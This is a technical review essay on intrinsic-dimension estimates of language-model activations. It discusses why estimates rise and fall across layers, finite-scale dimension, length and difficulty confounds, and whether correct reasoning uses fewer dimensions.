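Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, give unusually complete figures for two mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks. They applied TwoNN to 5,000 tokens drawn from ordinary text, not just to last tokens. These are some of the values for their 16-layer model:

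| Layer | 0 (token embeddings) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.18 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 15.0 | 13.4 | 10.4 |

In a smaller model with 12 layers, the intrinsic-dimension estimate peaked at 14.1 in layer 7 and ended at 10.0. In a separate training run, the rise and fall was already visible after 2,000 steps.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* extends the finding to 28 models, though it uses multiple-choice questions and fill-in templates instead of ordinary text. The hump is clearest in the multilayer perceptron's output at each layer, while the estimates for the hidden states change more smoothly. Most estimates lie between 5 and 37.

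### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer show that TwoNN, the Levina–Bickel estimator and Gride all aim at the same quantity, the pointwise dimension. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a random state falls within distance $r$ of the state $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

If the probability shrinks like $r^d$ as the ball gets smaller, this limit is $d$.

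A map $f$ is Lipschitz if some constant $L$ limits how much it stretches distances, so that two outputs are never more than $L$ times as far apart as their inputs. The proof that such a map cannot raise the dimension takes only a few lines. Every point within distance $\rho$ of $x$ lands within $L\rho$ of $y = f(x)$. The ball of radius $L\rho$ around $y$ therefore contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$. Write $\nu$ for the distribution of the outputs and $r$ for $L\rho$. If $\mu(B(x,\rho))$ behaves like $\rho^d$, then

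$$\nu(B(y,r)) \ge \left(\frac{r}{L}\right)^d$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log r$, which is negative for small $r$ and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$\frac{\log \nu(B(y,r))}{\log r} \le d - \frac{d \log L}{\log r}$$

The last term vanishes as $r$ goes to zero, so the dimension at $y$ is at most $d$. Intuitively, a higher dimension would require the points around $y$ to thin out faster than the inputs allow.

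A Lipschitz map can't raise dimension because it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. A map that is only continuous can. For example, Hilbert's space-filling curve maps a line segment continuously onto a full square, stretching tiny distances by factors that grow without limit.

Nearly every component of a neural network is Lipschitz, including linear layers, the usual activation functions, normalisation and the addition of a layer's output to its input. Standard attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, but not when inputs can be arbitrarily large. Schulte and Rügamer also list top-$k$ routing, the step by which a mixture-of-experts model chooses its subnetworks, as an exception, because the output can jump when the choice changes. These jumps don't seem to raise the dimension, because there are finitely many choices, the map is Lipschitz within each, and a finite union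 of sets has the same dimension as its highest-dimensional member.

So the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, but the estimates do. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimated patterns are "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimension. They show that assuming several separate manifolds doesn't resolve this contradiction, because the theorem applies to each manifold separately, and in an image classifier the estimates rise even for pictures from a single category.

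The theorem shows that the error of the estimate changes between layers, which is a weaker claim than "not at all", because an estimate with a changing error can still be informative. For example, suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly over a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. The typical gap between neighbours along the strip is 0.001, ten times the width, so TwoNN returns about 1. If a linear layer then stretches the width by a factor of 10,000, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN returns about 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases, so the error has changed, consistent with the theorem. But the rise in the estimate still reflects a real change, since the width was too small to matter at the spacing of the sample and is now equal to the length.

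The example is also consistent with the common practice of calling these estimates lower bounds, with the bound loose for the strip and tight for the square. Where the theorem applies and the estimates are lower bounds, the dimension at every layer before the peak must be at least the peak estimate.

### The last position is not the whole input

The theorem is about a cloud of points and the cloud that a layer maps it to. Measurements on a convolutional image classifier fit this description, because each point is the entire representation of one image and the next layer computes its output from that representation alone.

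In language models, researchers usually measure only the hidden state at the last position. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, its value after the next layer depends on the states at all positions:

$$h_n^{l+1} = F\left(h_1^l, h_2^l, \dots, h_n^l\right)$$

The measured cloud at layer $l+1$ is therefore not a function of the measured cloud at layer $l$. The theorem does apply to the full array of states, so the dimension of the arrays cannot rise for prompts of a fixed length. The dimension at the last position cannot exceed that of the array, but it can rise from layer to layer as attention brings in variation from other positions.

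Suppose every prompt ends in a question mark. In a model that adds no position information to its token embeddings, the last-position vectors all start out identical, so they form a single point with dimension 0. After one layer of attention, these vectors contain information from the earlier words and differ between prompts. If the earlier words could vary continuously in 12 independent ways, the dimension at the last position could rise from 0 to 12 without any layer increasing the dimension of the activations at all positions taken together.

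Schulte and Rügamer point out this dependence on earlier positions when they explain why the last position is a sensible choice. They still apply the theorem to the last position and count the early rise in Llama, Mistral and Pythia as a violation. Their own experiments with vision transformers provide a clear counterexample. They measured the class token, an extra position that the model uses to classify the image. A standard vision transformer starts this token from the same learned vector for every image, so the cloud begins as one point. The token then comes to vary with the image, so the cloud's true dimension has to rise.

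The same gap affects most of the other clouds in this literature. Wang and colleagues sample tokens from all positions, so two occurrences of "the" start with the same embedding and then diverge because their contexts differ. This probably explains much of the rise from 0.18 to 15. REMA's averages over an answer are not functions of the previous layer's averages either, because attention and the multilayer perceptron act on the individual states. The theorem applies even less to the perceptron outputs in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, since each is a function of the hidden state at its own layer but not of the perceptron output one layer earlier.

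For language models, then, a rise in the estimates doesn't prove that the estimators fail, but there is still reason to suspect them. The theorem does apply to convolutional image classifiers, and the estimates rise there too. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, accept the theorem and attribute the way estimates change across layers partly to the estimators. Their version of DANCo corrects for sample size, which should remove much of the bias, but in four convolutional networks its estimates still rose and fell with depth, much like those from TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator. Something other than dimension must change the estimates in those networks, and it probably affects transformers too.

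### A countable set has dimension zero

Another result of Schulte and Rügamer applies only to models that take tokens as input. The vocabulary is finite and each prompt has finitely many tokens, so the set of possible prompts is countable, meaning that one can list the prompts in a single sequence, starting with the shortest. A deterministic model produces exactly one hidden state for each prompt, layer and position, so the set of attainable hidden states at a layer is also countable.

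Every countable set has dimension zero in the strict sense. The pointwise dimension is also zero at any state that occurs with probability $c > 0$, because every ball around that state has probability at least $c$. As the ball's radius shrinks to 0, the numerator in the definition of the pointwise dimension stays between $\log c$ and 0 while the denominator goes to minus infinity, so the ratio goes to 0.

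This objection differs from that of Robinson and colleagues, who looked for irregular points among the token embeddings. Because the dimension is zero at every layer, the Lipschitz theorem has nothing to explain in language models. The objection would also settle the debate about reasoning unhelpfully, since correct answers, wrong answers and random strings would all have dimension zero.

The estimate of 0.18 at the embedding layer in Wang and colleagues' model comes close to this limit. It is nearly zero because common tokens repeat exactly. They excluded this layer when they used the profile, reasoning that repeated discrete vectors violate TwoNN's assumptions.

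In later layers, samples are far too small to reveal that the set of possible activations is discrete. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and a typical study uses 10,000 of them. Any sample is also finite and so has dimension zero under the strict definition, which would make it pointless to estimate dimension from any data.

### Dimension at a finite scale

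Researchers presumably mean dimension at some finite scale. A printed photograph is a finite set of ink dots, but it is two-dimensional at every distance between the spacing of the dots and the width of the page, regardless of its structure at smaller distances.

*Intrinsic dimension estimation for discrete metrics* (Macocco, Glielmo and colleagues, 2022) presents an estimator for data that are discrete from the start, such as DNA sequences. The limit of small radii is not well defined on a lattice, because no two distinct points can be closer than the lattice spacing. The method instead counts the neighbours within a smaller and a larger distance of each point, and finds the lattice dimension that would produce the observed ratio between the two counts. The analyst chooses the distances and repeats the estimate over a range of them to look for a plateau. Comparing the full distribution of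 the counts with the model's prediction can also reveal a bad fit that the dimension estimate alone would not show.

An intrinsic-dimension estimate can be meaningful for a finite set, even though the set's strict dimension is zero. For clusters of similar bacterial sequences, Macocco and colleagues estimated a dimension of about 2 when the larger distance was between roughly 15 and 40. They interpret this to mean that, among sequences about 20 mutations apart, the mutations are so correlated that only around two of the 20 can vary independently.

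Sentences can have degrees of freedom in the same sense. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 open slots and 50 possible words for each slot. The set of about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ possible sentences is finite, but it is natural to think of it as having 12 degrees of freedom, one for each slot. The researchers also tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices without changing how often each word appeared. In trained models, the TwoNN estimates tracked the number of independent choices, so they must be related to degrees of freedom, even if their values don't equal the number of choices.

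This reply addresses both the countability result and the Lipschitz theorem. A Lipschitz map can raise finite-scale dimension, as it did in the earlier example, where the strip had a finite-scale dimension of 1 before the layer and 2 after it.

Dimension at a finite scale depends not only on the surface but also on the number of points, the distances chosen and the relative widths of the directions. Stretching the surface can therefore change it, even though the surface's dimension in the strict sense stays the same. Anyone who reports a finite-scale dimension should state the scale and show that nearby scales give similar answers.

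Cheng and colleagues did this better than most. They tried a range of neighbour ranks, looked for a plateau by eye, and usually settled on the ratio of the distances to the 64th and 32nd neighbours, or something close to it. Halving or doubling these ranks hardly changed the estimates. But the scale was not very local. If 10,000 points fill a ten-dimensional ball uniformly, the 64 nearest the centre extend to about 60% of its radius. An estimate at that scale may be what one wants, but it describes the broad shape of the cloud rather than the flat neighbourhood that the word "manifold" suggests.

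Noise affects estimates more at smaller scales, as Gupta, Nagarsekar and Shah (2025) also describe in *eDCF*. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) proposes an estimator that chooses the neighbourhood from the data, so at least the analyst would not have to choose it. Studies of reasoning mostly report estimates at only one neighbourhood size, so readers can't tell whether the estimates plateau as the size changes.

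### Neighbour distances and the spread of variance

If rising estimates don't show rising dimension in the strict sense, their consistency across models needs another explanation. Schulte and Rügamer looked for one in the distances from which the estimates are calculated. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, they found that the last-position states of different prompts move apart from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts.

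For example, suppose the two nearest neighbours of a state are at distances 10 and 12. The estimate from this one ratio is $1/\ln(12/10)$, or about 5.5. Adding 10 to both distances raises the estimate to $1/\ln(22/20)$, or about 10.5. Doubling both distances leaves it at about 5.5, because their ratio is unchanged.

Schulte and Rügamer ruled out two possible causes of the growing distances. The ambient dimension is 4,096 at every layer, so it can't produce a change between layers. The average cosine similarity between states from different prompts hardly varies with depth, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The length of the hidden states does grow along with the distances, and they describe the result as an expansion in latent space.

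Expansion raises the estimates only if it is uneven, however, since multiplying every hidden state by the same number leaves all the ratios unchanged. A layer can expand the states unevenly by writing new information into directions that they barely used before. If the new parts are unrelated across prompts and spread over many directions, they add roughly the same amount to every squared distance. For example, if two distances are 10 and 12, adding 300 to their squares changes them to 20 and about 21.1, which raises the estimate from 5.5 to about 19.

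The variance of the cloud is then also spread over more directions, and Schulte and Rügamer measured this spread separately. They centred the states at each layer and computed the entropy of the eigenvalue shares, which is the logarithm of the effective rank as calculated from eigenvalues. Like the neighbour estimates, this entropy doesn't change when every state grows by the same factor. In all three language models, the entropy rose steeply in the early layers and fell in the later ones, closely following the Gride estimates. The two also matched in convolutional networks and vision transformers. They therefore suggest that the estimates mainly reflect how variance is distributed over linear directions.

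Hadfield's approximation gives a theoretical reason to expect this, because TwoNN on a Gaussian cloud should be close to the participation ratio when points are scarce. But two curves that both rise and fall with depth can resemble each other for many reasons, and some evidence seems to show that TwoNN and linear dimension behave differently. Lee and colleagues measured both in seven Pythia models of different sizes. The number of principal components needed for 99% of the variance was on the order of 1,000 and grew in proportion to the width of the hidden state, while the TwoNN estimates stayed around 10 in models of very different widths. In trained models, TwoNN also followed the meaningful structure of the sentences, while the component count followed superficial variety in the words.

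The results of Lee and colleagues are compatible with either view, even though they appear to contradict the entropy account. A component count at 99% of the variance mostly measures the tail of small eigenvalues, which barely affects the entropy. Suppose 95% of the variance is spread evenly over ten directions and the remaining 5% evenly over all the others. With 1,000 directions in total, it takes 802 components to reach 99%, and the effective rank is 15.3. With 4,000 directions, it takes 3,202 components, and the effective rank is 16.5. A linear measure can therefore grow fourfold with the width of the model while the entropy stays almost the same.

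A more decisive test would be to run Gride on noise with the same covariance, and therefore the same entropy, as the hidden states at each layer. If the noise gave the same profile, the spread of variance would be enough to explain it. Schulte and Rügamer do not report this comparison. Until someone does, entropy is the best available explanation of the profile's shape, but the support for it is only that entropy and the Gride estimates follow a similar pattern across layers.

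### Which uses of the estimates survive

Intrinsic-dimension estimates are least reliable as absolute values. Huang and colleagues generated points from a 70-dimensional Gaussian and multiplied each by its own random factor, so that some vectors were much longer than others. The original version of DANCo, which is among the most accurate estimators on standard benchmarks, returned 22.8. When they divided out the known factors, it returned 71.9. Hidden states can also differ in length, but nobody knows the right correction for them. In the convolutional networks, two variants of DANCo that differ only in how they treat the average angle between neighbours gave results 100 to 214 dimensions apart at the peak. Gupta, Nagarsekar and Shah report that even on test data of known dimension, their own method got the exact dimension at most 25% of the time, compared with 16.7% for maximum likelihood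 and 12.5% for TwoNN. It is accurate to say that "TwoNN returns about 8 for 5,000 states at this layer", but these tools cannot support the conclusion that reasoning has about eight degrees of freedom.

Comparing estimates across layers is more useful, as long as the differences aren't read as the number of dimensions gained or lost. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Antonello and Cheng, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's estimated dimension and how well its activations predict the brain responses of people listening to language. In Pythia 6.9B, both quantities came to peak at layer 13 during training.

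Wang and colleagues used the profile to design a model, giving wider subnetworks to the layers with high estimates and narrower ones to the rest while holding the total budget nearly constant. At the larger scale, this design averaged 56.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 56.0% for the best design with identical layers. They used only how the layers ranked, not the values of the estimates, and ranking the layers by entropy might have led to the same design. Whether the estimates measure dimension therefore hardly matters for this kind of use.

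Comparisons between layers are still risky as evidence about reasoning. Layers differ in how many near-duplicate states they contain, how much the lengths of the states vary and how widely the states spread in different directions, and each of these differences can change the estimates. Schulte and Rügamer recommend reporting entropy alongside the estimates, which takes little extra work and would show when a change in the estimates just reflects a change in entropy. A drop in the estimates in the late layers is not enough to show that a model "compresses" its reasoning onto a smaller manifold there.

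The soundest use of intrinsic-dimension estimates is to compare matched groups at a single layer. The Lipschitz theorem does not apply to this comparison, because no map takes one group to the other. If the groups also have the same number of points and the analyst uses the same neighbour ranks, both estimates should share much of the bias. The sentences of Lee and colleagues are a good model, because the groups had equal sizes, lengths and word frequencies, and differed only in the number of independent choices. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of real and shuffled text is nearly as good, although they sometimes chose different neighbour ranks for the two versions of the same corpus.

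Estimators can rank clouds in the wrong order even when the sample sizes match. DANCo gives 22.8 for the 70-dimensional cloud with unequal vector lengths but should return roughly 30 for a uniform ball of 30 dimensions, so it would rank the 70-dimensional cloud lower. Right and wrong answers could easily differ in how much their vector lengths vary, for example if the wrong ones include a few very long or degenerate texts with unusual hidden states. This can be checked by centring the states, rescaling them all to the same length and estimating again. Doing so removes at most one dimension, so if a gap of several dimensions between right and wrong answers disappears, it probably came from the vector lengths.

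## Whether better reasoning uses fewer dimensions

Recent work gives little support to the idea that better reasoning uses fewer dimensions because a model that knows how to solve a problem might need fewer directions to work through it. Harder problems tend to have higher-dimensional trajectories, but much of that comes from longer answers. When researchers compare answers by effective rank, correct ones tend to have more dimensions than wrong ones, or to lose fewer. The one strong result in favour of "fewer is better" is about the number of trainable parameters, not the dimensions of hidden states.

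### Hard problems have a higher effective dimension

Masoomi and colleagues study how a trajectory's dimension relates to the problem's difficulty. They define effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance among the tokens of a single answer. They compute it for shares of 90%, 95% and 99%, and a small classifier uses the three numbers to predict whether the problem was easy or hard.

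The first version of the paper, from July 2026, used one small model and about two dozen problems. A later revision uses three sizes of Qwen2.5 and 86 problems from MATH-500, half easy and half hard, with three answers per problem. The table gives the results at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. The two middle columns show how much higher the measure is for hard problems than for easy ones. The component counts leave out answers that hit the 1,200-token limit.

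| Model | AUC, easy or hard | Extra components for 95% | Extra participation ratio | Hard answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.90 | 53 | 2.45 | 12% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.94 | 76 | 4.13 | 11% |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 119 | 5.37 | 16% |

Layers at other depths give nearly the same AUC, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best layer. The two measures of dimension differ a lot in size, though. In the largest model, hard problems take 119 more components but raise the participation ratio by only about 5, so most of the extra components must carry very little variance.

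Masoomi and colleagues also prove that, for a given total variance, effective dimension is highest when the variance is equal in every direction. They describe such trajectories as representing the hardest tasks, but the proof applies to any covariance matrix and doesn't involve tasks. They acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why a difficult problem would spread the variance more evenly, so the evidence for a link to difficulty comes from the experiments.

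### Longer answers have more components

Models usually write more when a problem is hard, and a longer answer can have a higher effective dimension simply because it has more points. Suppose each token's hidden state were an independent draw, with variance spread evenly over far more directions than there are tokens. Capturing 95% of the variance would then take 190 components for a 200-token answer and 380 for a 400-token answer. The variance of real hidden states is much less evenly spread, so length has a smaller effect, but it still raises the effective dimension.

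Masoomi and colleagues report only one length check for effective dimension, in which they removed answers that hit the token limit. This shows that cut-off answers don't create the gap, but the comparison still includes both 1,100-token answers to hard problems and 300-token answers to easy ones.

The participation ratio helps somewhat here because it depends less on the number of points when it is small. If its true value is 20, independent Gaussian draws give estimates of about 18.8 from 300 tokens and 19.4 from 600, so doubling the length would not produce the gaps in the table. With a true value of 100, the estimates are 75 and 86, so length could easily produce those gaps.

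Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, corrected directly for length. They compared six models trained to reason at length against ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. Each model worked on 500 competitive programming problems, 500 mathematics problems from MATH, and 500 logic puzzles about whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it.

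For each answer, they took the hidden state at every tenth token and measured the dimension of these states in two ways, as the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance and as the TwoNN estimate. They then regressed each measure on the logarithm of the answer's length and correlated the residuals with difficulty. The table gives the median rank correlations.

| Measure | Problems | Models | Before correction | After correction |
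|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 90% | Programming | Reasoning | +0.65 | +0.18 |
| Components for 90% | Programming | Ordinary | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Components for 90% | Logic puzzles | Reasoning | +0.58 | 0.00 |
| Components for 90% | Logic puzzles | Ordinary | +0.07 | −0.26 |
| TwoNN | Programming | Reasoning | −0.41 | +0.03 |
| TwoNN | Programming | Ordinary | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| TwoNN | Logic puzzles | Reasoning | +0.05 | +0.11 |
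| TwoNN | Logic puzzles | Ordinary | +0.09 | +0.17 |

Nearly all the strong correlations disappear after correction. Before correction, the two measures give opposite trends on programming problems. As the problems get harder, the dimension of the reasoning models' trajectories rises when measured by counting components but falls when measured with TwoNN. Repeated phrases in the longer answers could explain the fall.

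The results for mathematics were mixed. This is the closest comparison with Masoomi and colleagues, because it also uses MATH problems and includes Qwen2.5 7B among the ordinary models. Their AUC of 0.96 for that model may therefore largely reflect the length of its answers. They could test this by checking how well the number of tokens alone predicts difficulty.

The correction may also remove too much. If a hard problem requires several separate lines of work, it takes more tokens and probably more directions, so removing the effect of length also removes part of a real effect. Gjølbye and colleagues also remove the effect of length from dimension but not from difficulty, which makes the corrected correlation smaller than a full partial correlation. If difficulty and length had a correlation of 0.8, for example, their +0.18 would correspond to a partial correlation of about 0.30, still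 less than half of the uncorrected figure.

### Predicting correctness without using dimension

Masoomi and colleagues also predict whether an answer will be right, but they don't use effective dimension. They project the hidden states onto the main components of the training answers and summarise the path with seven features: the average position, the spread along each component, the first state, the last state, the average velocity, and the mean and standard deviation of the speed. A logistic regression then uses these features to predict correctness on questions outside its training set.

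| Model | AUC from the first 20% of tokens | AUC from the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 7 billion | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The spread feature comes closest to measuring dimension, but it records how far the states vary along each component, not how many components matter. Masoomi and colleagues therefore did not test whether effective dimension separates right from wrong answers.

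LLM-Check, an earlier error detector included in their comparison, comes closer to measuring dimension. One of its scores is based on the log-determinant of the hidden states' covariance, much like Ma and colleagues' information volume. On whole answers, the score has an AUC of 0.81 for the smallest model and 0.83 for the largest, so something about the spread of the states does relate to correctness. But like information volume, it also depends on how much the states vary in each direction, so it doesn't measure dimension alone.

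All of these predictors could also reflect question difficulty. The questions come from the two ends of the difficulty scale, and models fail much more often on the hard ones. If a model solved 70% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, a predictor that used only a question's difficulty group would have an AUC of 0.81.

For the smallest model, the first fifth of the answer predicts correctness as well as the whole answer does, as one would expect if the signal came from the question. In the July version, the AUC from the first fifth rose from 0.81 to about 0.90 when the training set included other answers to the test questions, so recognising the question clearly helps predict correctness.

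### Good solutions need fewer trainable parameters

The title of Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looks like direct support for the idea that better reasoning uses fewer dimensions. However, their "intrinsic dimensionality" is a property of training. It is the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model can learn a task to a set accuracy:

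$$d_{\text{int}} = \min\{d : A(d) \ge \tau\}$$

Here $A(d)$ is the training accuracy with $d$ trainable parameters and $\tau$ is the required accuracy.

Prasad and colleagues varied the number of trainable parameters, $d$, with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model's weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Making the thin matrices wider, or using them on more weight matrices, increases $d$. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on GSM8K problems, with the solutions written in 14 styles. For each style, they tried 20 or 30 LoRA sizes and recorded the smallest one that reached the threshold, which was 63.0% for the larger model.

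These are five of the styles for the 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is an average over the GSM8K test set and five variants designed to be harder.

| Style of solution | Trainable parameters needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Program that Python runs | 1.49 million | 46.2% |
| Ordinary chain of thought from a larger Gemma model | 2.05 million | 42.0% |
| Explanation of one or two sentences | 3.92 million | 32.6% |
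| Concise equations | 533 million | 22.1% |
| Answer only | 5,246 million | 7.2% |

Across the 14 styles, those that needed fewer parameters tended to have higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller one. The next best predictor was how probable the solutions were under the model before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.63. Solution length predicted little. Changing the accuracy threshold hardly affected the results.

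Writing out the reasoning doesn't always reduce the number of parameters needed. On a set of puzzles that included counting rectangles and continuing number sequences, answers without any reasoning needed the fewest parameters and gave the best accuracy. This fits the general claim that a good way of writing solutions makes the task easier to learn.

But the claim has no bearing on the dimension of activations. A model that met the accuracy threshold before fine-tuning would need no trainable parameters, so its intrinsic dimensionality in this sense would be zero, but its hidden states would still vary in as many directions as before. Prasad and colleagues distinguish their measure from the kind of estimate that Levina and Bickel introduced, and Masoomi and colleagues also point out that the two quantities differ.

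When half of the short explanations in the training set led to wrong answers, the number of parameters needed rose from 3.92 million to 2,730 million. The number rose because a training set is hard to fit when half its solutions contradict the correct method, so this result doesn't mean that wrong reasoning is higher-dimensional.

### Training models to use more dimensions

In *Beyond Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Baidu and Peking University argue the opposite, that too few dimensions hold reasoning back. They say that earlier training confines a model to a low-dimensional "bias manifold" of familiar patterns, and that reinforcement learning then makes the model more confident, which narrows its trajectories further and keeps it from reaching unusual solutions. They state the narrowing as a proposition but don't prove it.

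The direct evidence is a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is correct from its effective rank and the model's uncertainty about the next token. The coefficient of effective rank is positive and statistically significant in three Qwen3 models: +0.56 for 4B, +0.29 for 14B and +0.50 for 32B. Correct answers therefore tend to have a higher effective rank than wrong ones, although the regression does not control for answer length or problem difficulty.

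Their training method, Manifold-Reshaping Policy Optimization (MRPO), has two stages. The first creates new solutions for fine-tuning. It takes the beginning of a wrong answer by the main model, an instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B, and samples eight continuations to find the directions the model is currently exploring. Gemma 3 4B then writes eight short fragments. The method inserts the fragment whose representation lies farthest outside those directions, and the main model continues from there. Wang, Yang and colleagues kept 10,000 of the resulting solutions that were correct and scored high on this criterion.

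The criterion is not very selective, because even a random vector would get nearly the maximum score. Eight continuations span at most seven directions once their mean is subtracted, and the hidden state has 2,560 entries, so a random vector would have more than 99.8% of its length outside those seven directions.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and favours those with above-average rewards. The reward for an answer $y$ is

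$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\,\bigl(1 + 0.5\,\mathrm{NormRank}(y)\bigr)$$

NormRank is the lowest effective rank across an answer's 64-token windows, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A wrong answer scores zero, however high its rank. The fixed window prevents a long answer from scoring higher just because it has more tokens.

The table shows what each part of the method adds. AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, has 30 problems a year. The mean also covers two sets of olympiad-level problems.

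| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 33.3% | 84.8% | 44.5% |
| GRPO | 46.7% | 36.7% | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| GRPO with rank reward | 50.0% | 30.0% | 89.6% | 45.6% |
| New solutions | 53.3% | 36.7% | 86.2% | 46.1% |
| New solutions, then GRPO | 53.3% | 43.3% | 87.8% | 49.0% |
| New solutions, then GRPO with rank reward | 56.7% | 43.3% | 88.8% | 49.8% |

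The rank reward directly tests whether more dimensions help, and it makes almost no difference. It lowers the mean by 0.4 points without the new solutions and raises it by 0.8 points with them, and most of that gain comes from one additional AIME problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues also repeated the full method with two other random seeds, which gave means of 48.6% and 49.4%. The average of the three runs is 49.3%, compared with 49.0% for the single run without the rank reward.

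Most of the gain comes from the new solutions, which raise the mean by 3 points when GRPO follows. They may help for reasons unrelated to rank, since 10,000 correct solutions to competition problems are useful training data. A fair test would fine-tune the same model on an equal number of correct solutions chosen without regard to geometry, but none of the comparisons does this.

The 4-billion-parameter model that Wang, Yang and colleagues trained was already well ahead of Qwen3 32B before their training, with a mean of 44.5% against 37.8%. They emphasise that the trained model beats Qwen3 32B, which has eight times as many parameters.

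Even the "high-dimensional" trajectories here have few dimensions by the standards of other studies. The highest average effective rank reported after training is 5.73, on MATH-500. So reasoning could be low-dimensional even if models would do better with a few more dimensions.

*Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* also uses effective rank in reinforcement learning to measure how widely a model explores, and it reports better benchmark results.

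### Wrong answers lose more rank as they go on

*Student Guides Teacher*, the earlier paper that introduced the first stage of MRPO, has somewhat better evidence about right and wrong answers. It takes 16 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and compares the effective rank of each answer's first 500 tokens with that of its last 500.

| Answers | Average fall in effective rank |
|---|---|
| Under 4,000 tokens, correct | 4.8% |
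| Under 4,000 tokens, wrong | 19.7% |
| Over 5,000 tokens, correct | 13.1% |
| Over 5,000 tokens, wrong | 27.0% |

Both measurements use 500 tokens, so the number of points can't explain the difference. Wrong answers lose more rank in both length groups, but the groups are broad, and the wrong answers probably come mostly from harder problems. The last 500 tokens may also contain different kinds of text, since correct answers usually end with a result and a check of it, while wrong ones may end partway through another attempt or in repetition.

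### Difficulty and correctness can pull in opposite directions

Put together, these studies don't support a general rule that better reasoning uses fewer dimensions.

| Work | What it counts | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masoomi and colleagues | Components for 95% of variance | Easy and hard problems | More for hard problems |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | Components for 90%, corrected for length | Easy and hard problems | Weak or no relation for reasoning models |
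| *Beyond Alignment* | Effective rank | Right and wrong answers | Higher for right answers |
| *Student Guides Teacher* | Fall in effective rank | Right and wrong answers | Larger for wrong answers |
| Prasad and colleagues | Trainable parameters | Styles of solution | Fewer for better styles |

Comparisons between models also don't support the rule that better reasoning uses fewer dimensions. Ma and colleagues found that the models whose activations had the lowest dimensions were often not the best.

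Hard problems have higher-dimensional trajectories, and models get more of them wrong, yet *Beyond Alignment* finds that wrong answers have lower-dimensional trajectories than correct ones. Both findings can be true if hard problems call for more varied reasoning, while failed attempts at any given problem are less varied than successful ones, for example because some of them get stuck.

When easy and hard problems are pooled, the comparison between right and wrong answers depends on the mix of problems. Suppose right answers have an effective dimension of 100 on easy problems and 150 on hard ones, and wrong answers have 10 fewer dimensions at both levels. If a model solves 90% of the easy problems and 20% of an equal number of hard ones, its right answers average 109 dimensions and its wrong answers 134. Correct reasoning would appear to use fewer dimensions, although it uses more at each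 level of difficulty.

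## Whether the difference between right and wrong answers survives controls

Researchers usually compare right and wrong answers pooled from many questions. When they compare answers to the same question instead, probes usually predict correctness less well, and in one study the probes do no better than chance. Nobody seems to have compared the dimension of activations for right and wrong answers to the same question, so we don't know whether any of the reported gaps in dimension come from correctness itself.

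### How a gap can arise without any effect of correctness

Difficulty is the most obvious rival explanation. Imagine that a model answers 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard ones and gets 30 right. The hidden states of each easy answer have dimension 10 and those of each hard answer have dimension 20, whatever the outcome. The average dimensions are then

$$\text{right: } \frac{90 \times 10 + 30 \times 20}{120} = 12.5 \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{10 \times 10 + 70 \times 20}{80} = 18.75$$

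Correct reasoning appears to use a third fewer dimensions, although right and wrong answers to the same question don't differ in dimension. Dimension would still predict correctness with an AUC of 0.81. The gap would reverse if answers to hard questions had the lower dimension. Masoomi and colleagues write that their effective dimension can predict both difficulty and correctness for a single answer, but if it predicts difficulty, it will also predict correctness to some extent, because models get hard questions wrong more often.

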